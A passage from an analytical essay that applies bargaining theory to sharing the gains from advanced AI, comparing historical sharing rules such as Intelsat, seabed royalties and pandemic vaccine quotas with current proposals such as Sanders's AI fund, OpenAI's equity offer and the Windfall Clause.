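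Singh and colleagues blame the poor scores on the human examples, since people often accept an early deal instead of looking for one that would be better for both. In the hen experiment, 99% of agreements used all the hens, but dividing one good efficiently is easy. It is harder with several goods that the parties value differently, because they have to find out who wants what. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites evidence that human negotiators routinely miss trades that would benefit both sides. AI could be very useful in finding these trades, but people might not accept the Nash division of the gains, since they often choose equal money instead.

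AI systems may also disagree with each other about fairness. Stastny and colleagues found that learning agents cooperated much less when they had been trained on different principles. In one of their games, two agents collect coins on a grid. Some coins pay out only if both agents reach them together, while an agent can take the others alone. Always taking the joint coins gives the largest total but benefits one agent more, so a principle that also values equality sometimes lets the other agent take a coin alone. The agents punished some of their partners' moves as violations, even though those moves served a different impartial principle.

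The agents that could switch principles avoided this mistake because, before punishing a partner, they checked whether it was following another acceptable principle. They had only a short list of principles to check. A government watching a rival's AI programme would find it much harder to tell a different idea of fairness from a broken promise.

### Bargaining over the rule

Each rule favours somebody, so choosing a rule is itself a bargaining problem. In the race, A will prefer the Nash solution, which gives it 7,848 units, and B will prefer the largest-total solution, which gives A 5,000, or 2,848 fewer.

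They could toss a coin to choose the rule. With logarithmic utility, A would value that gamble the same as a guaranteed 6,264 units, and B would value it the same as 3,280. These add up to only 9,544 units, so both would prefer a fixed compromise, such as 6,500 for A and 3,500 for B. But many compromises would be better for both than the coin toss, so they would need some way to choose one.

Using one of the two rules to make that choice doesn't help, because each rule leads back to its own original division. Suppose A and B consider only divisions that give A between 5,000 and 7,848 units. Both rules satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the Nash solution still gives A 7,848 units and the largest-total solution still gives A 5,000.

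Stastny and colleagues suggest training AI agents to deliberate together about which axioms a rule should satisfy. This could work if the agents disagreed because they had not thought the axioms through, but it would work less well if each agent could calculate which axioms favoured its own side, as A and B easily could.

Training may also get people to use the same rule. In *Focal points and bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) conditioned people to use four different bargaining solutions and then studied whether the habits lasted. According to Moore and colleagues, people were harder to push towards the solution with the largest total payoff, so some rules are probably easier to establish than others. AI developers could similarly agree to train their negotiating systems on one rule, but firms whose customers expected to lose from it would have a reason to choose another.

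If A and B had even odds, every rule would give each of them half, so they wouldn't disagree over which rule to use. This gives them another reason to agree on shares before either pulls ahead, and not just on a formula to apply later.

### From students to states and firms

The participants in the money experiments were mostly students bargaining anonymously for small sums. Those in Paris earned an average of about €11 from bargaining. Governments and firms have expert advisers, answer to voters or shareholders, and expect to deal with each other again, so they may worry more about setting a precedent.

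Evidence suggests that bargaining power counts for more in real markets than in experiments. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers paid lower prices and experienced traders captured more of the surplus. This fits Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, in which patience determines the split. Most of these sales were also small compared with a deal over AI, but people were trading for their own purposes, not for a study.

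The finding about scale seems more likely to carry over, because it concerns what the parties can see. People equalised money when both could observe what each would earn. Two firms sharing revenue from a joint AI product would have similar information, so an equal split would be an obvious proposal. Two states bargaining over security or control of an AI system would have no common unit for measuring their gains and would know little about how much the other valued each outcome. Equal gains would then be hard to define, so rules that ignore scale, such as the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, would be more plausible.

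A strong state would also be less willing to split the gains equally the more it had to give up. If A had a 95% chance of winning the race, it would value racing at 6,310 units and would lose 21% of that by accepting an equal split. In the hen experiment, when the stronger person had to give up a similar share, between a fifth and a third of agreements were equal. A student might give up a euro or two to avoid an argument, but a government would have to justify to its voters giving up a fifth of what it expected from racing.

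## Sharing rules that states, courts and firms have adopted

Governments, courts and firms have also had to divide gains, with far higher stakes than in these student experiments. They have seldom taken their rules from bargaining theory.

### Intelsat and votes tied to use

In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, an organisation that owned and ran a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members invested capital and paid for the capacity they used. In exchange, they got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technology.

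The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite system alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US wanted partners because a shared system would be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and because other countries had to build or permit the ground stations. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology.

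Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States got 60.1%, partly because the founders also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those between the mainland and Hawaii. The agreement limited later members to a combined 17% of the votes and guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%.

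The allies got some protection in return. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement.

The Shapley value can measure how much power these rules gave each side. Suppose supporters of a proposal join in a random order, and the credit goes to whoever completes a winning group. If the Europeans voted as one bloc and the other three allies as another, the average credit would be:

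| | United States | Europe | Canada, Australia and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 60.1% | 31.4% | 8.5% |
| Power over ordinary decisions | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Power over the fourteen important kinds | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Power over budgets, contracts and launches after 60 days | 67% | 17% | 17% |

The supermajority rules therefore mattered more to the allies than their exact percentages did. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

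The United States got these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American share of votes at 40%, however much the country used the system, and moved management from an American company, COMSAT, to Intelsat itself by 1979. It also let members set up regional systems more easily. In the 1980s and 1990s those systems and fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business. Intelsat charged the same prices everywhere, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. Rich members lost interest in supporting this arrangement, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to court poor countries. Intelsat was privatised in 2001.

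Usage is a practical measure because members can observe it and it rises and falls with their interest in the system. But it also follows wealth, so a country with few telephones had few votes, however much it needed better communications. Somebody also has to define usage, and the rule about long domestic calls shows how a technical definition can favour the strongest member. An AI organisation that used this measure would have to decide whether to include a developer's use of its own models, which could greatly change the leader's share.

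The early terms suited the United States because the first decisions mattered most to it. It got the geostationary satellites it wanted, which could serve poor countries with cheaper ground stations. The allies could accept a weak position at first because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. B would have much less reason to accept such terms if A's lead in AI were likely to grow.

### A formula for the seabed

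Intelsat's founders tied members' influence to their use of the system. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the deep seabed outside national jurisdiction, has tried to design a rule for sharing money that starts from population and need. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals in this part of the seabed are the common heritage of humankind, and states must share the financial benefits equitably, with particular attention to developing countries.

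The International Seabed Authority's *Development of rules, regulations and procedures on the equitable sharing* (2021) compares three formulas for distributing royalties. In the first, a state's share is proportional to

P × (average income ÷ the state's income)^η,

where P is its share of the member states' total population, both incomes are per person, and η sets how strongly the formula favours poor countries. At η = 0, only population counts. At η = 1, a country with half the income of another gets twice as much per person. The second formula adds a minimum and a maximum share. The third takes the square root of the expression above, which reduces the influence of both population and income.

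The results for η = 1 differ widely:

| Country | Share of population | Income per person | First formula | Square-root formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51% | $1,916 | 27.72% | 7.23% |
| China | 21.23% | $9,320 | 5.90% | 3.34% |
| Pakistan | 3.19% | $1,535 | 5.38% | 3.18% |
| Somalia | 0.22% | $107 | 5.41% | 3.19% |
| Tuvalu | under 0.01% | $5,475 | under 0.001% | 0.0125% |

The Authority's Finance Committee considered the shares of all member states and found that the square-root formula produced the least inequality and the greatest welfare. The result looks less equal per person. Out of $500 million, India would get about $36 million, or 3 cents per person. Tuvalu, which has roughly 11,000 people and almost three times India's average income, would get $62,500, or nearly $6 per person.

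None of these formulas is a bargaining solution, since none contains a disagreement point. The committee justified them by Aristotle's principle that people should receive goods in proportion to their claims. The formulas also don't maximize total utility. If utility is the logarithm of income and each country shares its income equally, giving the whole $500 million to Somalia would maximize the total, because its people would still be the poorest in the table after receiving it. The welfare weights are a compromise between equal ownership and helping the poor, and states can adjust them through η.

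The committee avoided an open-ended argument about η by inferring it from the scale states had already agreed for their UN budget contributions. This is a useful precedent for choosing bargaining weights, because states that have accepted a scale for paying into one institution will find it harder to call the same scale unreasonable when another institution pays out. But the UN scale divides a modest bill, and a state might reject it for a much larger sum.

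The committee also doubted that direct payments were worthwhile, because many countries would receive so little. It suggested a fund for shared purposes such as marine research and training. Greenpeace, which opposes deep-sea mining, also concluded in a 2026 analysis that developing countries would get only token payments under the Authority's proposals.

States have still not adopted a formula. In July 2026, the International Seabed Authority's finance committee was discussing a Common Heritage Fund but had not settled whether the fund should distribute benefits directly or indirectly (*Report of the Finance Committee*, 2026). The Authority has approved no commercial mining, so there are no benefits to distribute. Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle (2026) report in *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* that the mining rules remain unfinished and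 that 46 countries want a pause or moratorium.

Another problem is that a country that can mine without the Authority has little reason to accept any of its formulas. The United States never joined the convention and says the convention's mining rules don't bind it. Tsioumanis and colleagues report that African states complained about mining applications made outside the convention that overlap with some 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Authority's own mining arm.

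### Fixed percentages for vaccines and genetic data

Two recent agreements use simple percentages instead. The World Health Assembly adopted the World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Its text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), sets a target for each participating manufacturer to make 20% of its current production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO in a pandemic emergency. Manufacturers would donate at least 10% of production and offer the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

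This is an exchange as well as a form of aid, because manufacturers need samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and poorer countries often have them. Indonesia showed this leverage in 2007 when it withheld bird flu samples, complaining that companies used them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a sharing agreement for pandemic influenza. Poorer countries have nothing comparable to withhold in the case of seabed minerals.

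The percentages are not yet in force, because governments accepted them before agreeing on how to make companies honour them. Under the WHO (2025) resolution, countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted an annex on how the exchange will work. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes competing African and European proposals, which differ on where to hold the data and when a user's duty to share benefits should begin. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should include complete contracts for manufacturers or only minimum requirements. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year, and in November they reaffirmed the goal of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to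 finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Governments created the Cali Fund under the UN biodiversity convention to collect voluntary payments from companies that profit from genetic data taken from nature, including makers of medicines and cosmetics. It asks them for 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. Its designers mentioned a possible $1 billion a year, but by October 2026, some 20 months after it opened, the fund had received $7,085 from three companies, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). One policy expert said that companies may ask why they should pay when their competitors don't. The pharmaceutical industry's federation said that the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use the data.

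The rules for spending this money are much more developed than the means of collecting it. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision for the October 2026 conference in Yerevan, would allow early payments once the fund reached $150 million. The fund has about 0.005% of that amount. Of every $100, the decision would direct $50 to indigenous peoples and local communities. The other $50 would go to eligible countries, with $10 divided equally, $5 according to income, and $35 according to an index of biodiversity. At the conference, ministers still disagreed about whether companies should pay on all their revenue or only on products that use genetic data.

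### The Nash solution in court

Courts can enforce a division, but they have to justify the numbers. When a company infringes an American patent, the court can award a reasonable royalty based on what the two sides would have agreed to before the infringement began. Some expert witnesses used the Nash solution to estimate that royalty.

The leading case is *VirnetX v. Cisco*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2014. VirnetX owned patents on secure communication and accused Apple of using them in features such as FaceTime. VirnetX's expert estimated the extra profit Apple made from FaceTime. He started from a 50–50 split, then reduced VirnetX's share to 45% because VirnetX had the weaker bargaining position. National Law Review reports that the result was $588 million by one method of estimating the profit and $606 million by another. The jury awarded $368 million for the patents in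 the case.

The appeals court threw out the award, partly because of this testimony. It agreed with earlier courts that had rejected the Nash solution when the expert hadn't shown that "the premises of the theorem actually apply" (quoted in *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin*, 2014). The court compared the 50–50 starting point to a rule of thumb that gave patent owners 25% of the profits, which it had already rejected because the figure wasn't tied to the facts of a particular case. It also worried that juries who heard an even split proposed would hesitate to move far from it.

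The court's objection is consistent with bargaining theory, in which an even split applies only to the surplus, not the whole profit. Suppose a patented feature adds $100 million to a phone maker's profit, but the company could keep $80 million of that with a different design. If the patent owner would get nothing without a deal, the surplus is $20 million and the owner's half is $10 million. An expert who splits the whole $100 million evenly gives the owner $50 million, five times as much.

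Lawyers disagreed about whether the method could still be used. Law360's *A Guide To Understanding Fed. Circ.'s VirnetX Opinion* (2014) argued that the decision did not logically rule out the Nash solution, though courts might now demand more evidence. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon thought the court had effectively ended its use, since real disputes would rarely meet the theorem's conditions. VirnetX won a large award after a retrial, and the appeals court upheld the award in 2019, but by then VirnetX's case relied on licences it had sold. In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), the full appeals court also rejected an expert's reading of past licences, because the contracts did not support it. Courts will apparently accept a figure from bargaining theory only if someone can prove its inputs, and AI's gains would be much harder to measure than those from a telephone feature.

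### Direct uses of the theory

Ideas close to the bargaining solutions have had more success elsewhere, mostly on smaller or more technical problems. In the 1930s the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal agency, had to divide the cost of dams that served navigation, flood control and electricity among those purposes. The share assigned to electricity affected how much the agency could claim its power cost to produce, a figure that private power companies were watching.

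Straffin and Heaney (1981), in *Game Theory and the Tennessee Valley Authority*, describe one method that its consultants considered. It charges each purpose what it adds to the cost of serving the other two, then divides the remaining cost in proportion to what each purpose could still save compared with building alone. The figures are in millions of dollars:

| Purpose | Cost of building alone | Cost added to the other two | Charge under this method | Charge under the Shapley value |
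|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 163.5 | 45.2 | 117.5 | 117.8 |
| Flood control | 140.8 | 33.8 | 99.2 | 100.8 |
| Electricity | 250.1 | 111.0 | 196.0 | 194.0 |

Each purpose saves about 39% of the most it could have saved before the other two would have done better on their own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, published some 40 years later, uses the same principle. The consultants had also arrived at the idea of the core, since they wanted no purpose to pay more than it would alone. The agency ultimately relied on judgement instead of following any formula exactly, but a closely related method became standard for American federal dams. The purposes were all items in one government's accounts, so none of them could reject the bargain.

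Runways pose a similar problem, because large aircraft need longer ones than small aircraft do. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that the Shapley value divides the cost of each section of runway equally among the aircraft that need it. Suppose three aircraft need runways that cost 30, 50 and 80. All three share the first 30, the two larger ones share the next 20, and the largest pays the last 30, so they pay 10, 20 and 50. Littlechild and Thompson used this rule in 1977 to calculate landing fees for Birmingham airport in England. Those fees were part of a study rather than an actual tariff, and airports more commonly charge by weight.

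The website Spliddit, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University launched in 2014, used the Nash solution to divide inheritances and other collections of goods. Each person divided 1,000 points among the items, and the site chose the division with the largest product of points. Suppose Ann gives a piano 500 points, a car 400 and a painting 100, while Ben gives them 450, 150 and 400. The largest product is 900 × 400, so Ann gets the piano and the car and Ben gets the painting. Ben would prefer Ann's share to his own, but if the piano were removed from it, he would prefer the painting. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2016) proved in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* that under this method, removing a single item from another person's share is always enough to end any envy of it. People used Spliddit voluntarily, but they had usually agreed beforehand to share, and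 they started from equal claims.

*Paying for News* (Holder, Mateen and colleagues, 2023) estimated the extra value that Google and Meta create together with American publishers and, citing bargaining theory, split it evenly. On this basis, Google owed publishers $10 billion to $12 billion a year and Meta about $1.9 billion. A bill in Congress that would have forced the companies to negotiate did not pass, but Canada passed a similar law in 2023. Google agreed to pay Canadian publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year, while Meta avoided paying under the law by removing news from its services in Canada. Companies have this outside option whenever a law requires payment only for using something. Meta's choice suggests either that news was worth much less to it than such estimates assume or that it was willing to lose money to avoid a precedent.

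### Stakes and enforcement

Across these cases, acceptance depended less on how well anyone could justify the formula than on what the parties stood to lose and who could hold them to it:

| Rule | Stakes | Who could enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's votes by use | High | Members, who needed one another's business and ground stations | Revised after nine years; ended in 2001 |
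| Seabed royalties by population and income | Uncertain | The Authority, but not against non-members | Not adopted |
| 20% of pandemic products | High | WHO, through contracts that are still under negotiation | Not yet in force |
| 1% of profits from genetic data | Up to $1 billion a year hoped for | Nobody | $7,085 collected |
| Even split of patent profits | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Courts | Rejected without proof |
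| Shared costs of federal dams | Hundreds of millions of dollars | One government | A related method became standard |
| Spliddit's largest product | Usually small | The users' own agreement | Used voluntarily |

These few cases differ in many other ways, so they can't prove that enforcement was decisive. They suggest that a precise formula is easier to agree on when one authority controls the money or the parties have already decided to share. Intelsat's rule is the only one here that powerful states adopted and followed for decades while the stakes were high. Its percentages came from negotiation, and the strongest member supported it for its own strategic reasons.

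States have also found it easier to write rules for paying money out than to make anyone pay it in. The Cali Fund has almost no income, though its draft specifies the split between countries and communities to the nearest tenth. A well-designed formula for sharing AI's gains could also have little money to divide if the duty to pay is left until later.

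## Current proposals for sharing AI's gains

Politicians, AI companies and researchers have proposed many ways to share AI's gains, and several start where the Cali Fund is weakest, with who has to pay. None of the main proposals derives its percentages from a bargaining solution. We can still read each one as a bargain by asking who the parties are and what they would get without it:

| Proposal | Parties | Without a deal | Shares or weights | Closest rule |
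|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders's bill | American public; AI companies' shareholders | Shareholders keep all the stock | Half each; every American counts equally and foreigners don't count | Even split of the whole, not of the surplus |
| OpenAI's offer of stock | AI companies; US government | Companies keep the stock but still face regulation | 5% for the public | Side payment |
| Anthropic's ideas for income support | Workers; companies and other taxpayers | Workers bear their own losses | More for those AI harms | None, but the baseline is a world without AI |
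| Liam Byrne's British fund | British state; firms that need its help | Firms wait, or build elsewhere | Depends on what the state provides | Loosely, the Shapley value |
| Windfall Clause | AI developers; everyone else | The winner keeps its profits | Rises with profits | Insurance bought early |
| OpenAI's 2025 restructuring | Its nonprofit; Microsoft; other investors and staff | The old profit cap stays | 26%, 27% and 47% | Negotiation |
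| William MacAskill's international project | US; its partners | Separate projects | 52% of votes for the US | Weighted voting |
| Nick Bostrom's open global investment | Anyone with money to invest | Existing owners keep the shares | Proportional to investment | None |
| GovAI's benefit-sharing options | Leading AI states; other states | Other states buy what they can | Not fixed | Side payments |

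### Half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, including data centres, chips and robotics. Each would issue new shares until a public fund held half of its stock. Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

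The bill's stated reason for giving each person an equal claim is that AI gets its value from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, but the payments would go only to Americans. An annual payout of 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. Shared among everyone in the world, it would be about $42 each. That would still be a larger proportional gain for someone living on $1,000 a year than $1,030 would be for an American living on $50,000.

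Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. DeHaven takes present ownership as the baseline, while Sanders starts from a common inheritance.

Neither starting point leads to 50%. As with the patent profits in *VirnetX v. Cisco*, bargaining theory supports an even split of the surplus rather than the whole value. The owners might move the business abroad, as critics quoted by The Center Square predict. Suppose a company is worth 100 in the United States and 70 elsewhere. Its owners would leave rather than keep 50. The surplus from staying is 30, which is the most the public could take without driving them away, and an even split would give the public 15. The bill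 contains rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax. If those rules reduced the value of leaving to 40, the owners would stay and pay, so the public's share depends as much on these rules as on the percentage the bill sets.

Sanders calls the tax one-time, but companies would also owe it on any shares they issue later. For each new share sold to an investor, the fund would get another one free. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after the first payment, half of it owned by the fund, and wants to raise $20 billion. The fund will own half of the enlarged company, and the new investors will want shares worth the $20 billion they paid. The company must then be worth $240 billion for the old private owners to keep their $100 billion. Every dollar raised must therefore add two dollars to the company's value before the old owners gain anything. Companies could borrow instead, but the rule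 would discourage selling shares, which AI developers have relied on heavily to raise money. Laufer and colleagues found a similar problem in splitting revenue, where the way the gains are divided affects how large they are.

The annual payments are uncertain too. The fund could not sell its shares. Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, but he acknowledged to Roll Call that many AI firms are not profitable (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for it to receive $350 billion.

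The bill also divides influence. Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no", and a seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority. If thousands of small shareholders held the rest, it would need only a few of them to pass its own proposals. By the Shapley measure of voting power used for Intelsat, it would have nearly all the power. If it held only 5% of the votes, it would have about 5% of the power. But the commission's board members could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. If investors expected that, the shares would be worth less and the dividend would be smaller. Someone who cares mainly about safety may think this worthwhile, but the $7 trillion estimate uses valuations from before any such fall in share prices.

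The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress. It went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists him as its only sponsor.

The public is much keener. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) questioned 1,690 American adults, and nearly seven in ten supported making AI firms transfer half their stock to a public fund. Diamant's *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) reports that support was 64% among those told that Sanders backed the idea. In a July poll of 1,000 adults, reported in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), people could pick from seven AI policies. The most popular was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay all Americans a dividend, but only 39.9% chose it. The two polls covered different policies, so their figures aren't directly comparable,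 but they suggest that many people support sharing AI's wealth when asked about it but don't consider it a priority.

### What would 5% pay for?

OpenAI has suggested giving the government a 5% stake in the company and hopes other AI companies will do the same. In early July the talks were still very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The stock could go into something like the "Public Wealth Fund" in OpenAI's industrial policy paper. That fund would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could distribute the returns to households (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

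If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the same payout rate would yield about $100 a year for each American. If only OpenAI gave 5%, at a valuation of $1 trillion, each American would get about $7 a year. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part. Like the companies that ignored the Cali Fund, each may be reluctant to pay if its competitors don't.

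In a 2021 essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that companies above a certain size contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If the public kept those shares, it would own 5% of each company after about two years and half after about 27.

Analyzing this as a bargain requires knowing what the companies get for their 5%. If the government's cooperation accounted for a tenth of a company's final value, an even split of that surplus would give the government 5% of the company. Cooperation might include faster permits or reliable access to power. But the White House was also deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. If a company pays mainly to avoid delays that serve no safety purpose, the payment rewards a threat. Kohlberg and Neyman's regulator had the same kind of leverage.

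Owning the stock could also make the government a more lenient regulator. Zuckerman (2026) argues in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that a fund might simply shield AI companies from regulation and competition. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a public relations stunt or a bid for political favour. If regulation became more lenient, people who don't own AI stock might gain a small dividend but lose some protection, and nobody represents them separately in the negotiation.

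President Trump has said that pieces of the AI industry "could be given to the American public". In June his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, favoured putting the shares in Trump Accounts, a type of personal investment account, while his Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Semafor reported that they had not decided, and executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic. The choice affects control as well as money, because a single fund could vote its shares as a block, while millions of small accounts probably could not.

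### Charging for public help

The US government got its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants, so both sides gave something up. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that this would be harder to repeat with AI companies because they are worth so much more. At market prices, a tenth of a $1 trillion company would cost $100 billion.

In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, which would take a share of profits that public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help to create. Electricity is one such asset. By July, 315 more data-centre projects had applied to join the British grid, and some firms were being offered connection dates as late as 2033.

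Suppose a data centre is worth £1 billion if it connects soon and £600 million if it has to wait. An early connection creates a surplus of £400 million, and an even split gives the fund £200 million, or a fifth of the project's value. If applicants outnumber connections, the state could make applicants bid and collect most of the £400 million. But if the firm could build an equally useful centre in another country, worth £900 million net, the state could charge it no more than £100 million.

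This proposal comes closer than any other in the table to paying for contribution, and it gives the firms a reason to agree. But a foreign developer that needs nothing scarce from Britain would owe nothing, even if its systems replaced British workers. IFOW, a British research institute on work, argues that Britain can't copy Sanders's plan because the leading firms aren't national assets that Britain can tax. It adds that British workers are already producing data that could train their replacements. Byrne counts data among the assets the fund could charge for, but that data would give Britain little bargaining power if firms could collect similar data elsewhere.

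Byrne also gives a political reason for a fund. In a King's College London poll that he cites, 65% of the British public expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected society to share them fairly. He worries that workers who expect to gain nothing from AI will be slow to adopt it. Being able to slow adoption gives workers a little bargaining power, and a dividend could persuade them to cooperate.

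### Equal payments or compensation

In a June 2026 essay quoted by Roll Call, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a significant fraction of workers would probably need long-term income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for it. Anthropic has also proposed investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are most exposed to AI.

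An equal dividend looks generous compared with targeted payments only if most people need the money equally. Suppose one American in twenty lost their livelihood to AI. The $350 billion a year that would give everybody about $1,030 could instead give each of those 17 million people more than $20,000. With logarithmic utility, the targeted payments would do far more good in total. But officials would have to decide whose job loss AI had caused, and most voters would receive nothing. These are good practical reasons to prefer an equal dividend even if people's needs are unequal.

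### Promises made before the profits arrive

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI developers commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In its illustrative schedule, a firm would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a firm that made $2 trillion would owe $209 billion.

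A promise like this costs little when the firm signs. If the firm thinks it has a 1% chance of making $2 trillion and will otherwise owe nothing, the expected cost is about $2 billion. The firm may also gain from its rivals' promises. Suppose two firms have equal chances of winning a prize of 100, and their haste creates a 40% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30. If both promise to give away a fifth of the prize, they have less to gain from winning and may take more care. If the chance of disaster then falls to 20%, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 80 = 32 after the donation.

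*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models when firms racing to develop AI would sign a windfall clause. Firms in the model gained from joining under a wide range of conditions, and joined more often when the competition was more dangerous. They rarely wanted to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals were. This result is encouraging, but a real firm that had won the race would face far more pressure from its shareholders than a firm in the model.

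In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and promised anything above the caps to the nonprofit that controlled it. In October 2025 it replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit got about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

The two arrangements differ most when the gains are largest. Suppose the capped claims had added up to $500 billion:

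- If the company were worth $500 billion or less, the nonprofit would get nothing under the caps and 26% under the new division.
- At about $676 billion, it would get the same under both.
- At $10 trillion, it would get $9.5 trillion under the caps and $2.6 trillion under the new division.

The nonprofit therefore gave up most of its claim on the gains from a transformative success in exchange for a more certain share of the gains from a modest one. It also received a warrant for additional shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years, which recovers some of what it gave up.

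OpenAI's restructuring was a real bargain over AI's gains, and the parties' alternatives shaped it. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have halved a planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Microsoft had existing contracts to protect. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, could have gone to court. They acted somewhat like trustees for the public, which took no direct part in the talks. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors, so it has much more control than its 26% share of the stock alone would give it. Outsiders don't know what each party expected if talks failed, so they can't tell whether the Nash solution would have produced similar shares.

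### Votes, investments and access for other countries

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed an international project to build advanced AI in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes. This resembles Intelsat's guarantee that the American share would not fall below 50.5%, and presumably has the same purpose of getting the strongest party to join. As with Intelsat, the voting rule matters more than the exact percentage, because the United States would have all the power if a simple majority decided.

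Suppose instead that important decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and that twelve partners have 4% each. The United States then needs the support of any four partners, and it has 69% of the power by the Shapley measure. If the partners always voted together, they and the United States would each have half the power. The partners would gain more by agreeing to vote as a bloc than by negotiating for another percentage point of the votes each.

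Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes dividing ownership by investment. Private companies would develop the technology under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares. This needs few new institutions and could make a race less intense. If A and B each owned 5% of whatever the other won, the loser would get the same 500 units as under the small guarantee described earlier, as long as the winner respected foreign shareholders' rights.

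But when people buy shares at the market price, the gains that investors already expect go to the earlier owners. If investors already expect a company to be worth $1 trillion, someone who pays $1,000 gets shares worth $1,000. Newcomers share only in later surprises, good or bad. People without savings can't take part at all. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the poorest half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth, so if everyone invested in proportion to wealth, they would get about 2% of the shares. Governments could invest on their citizens' behalf, though the poorest governments have little to invest either.

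The options that Clare, Manning and Dennis set out for GovAI, such as access to AI systems, are side payments and don't set anyone's share of the gains. Their effect depends on how much better they are than the recipient's alternative. Suppose a leading state offers another country access if it adopts common safety standards. The access is worth 60 to that country, but adopting the standards would reduce its net gain to 45. If it could download a free but slightly weaker system worth 50, it would refuse the offer. A state that wants to secure cooperation on safety would have to improve its offer as the free systems improved.

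### Why simple shares are popular

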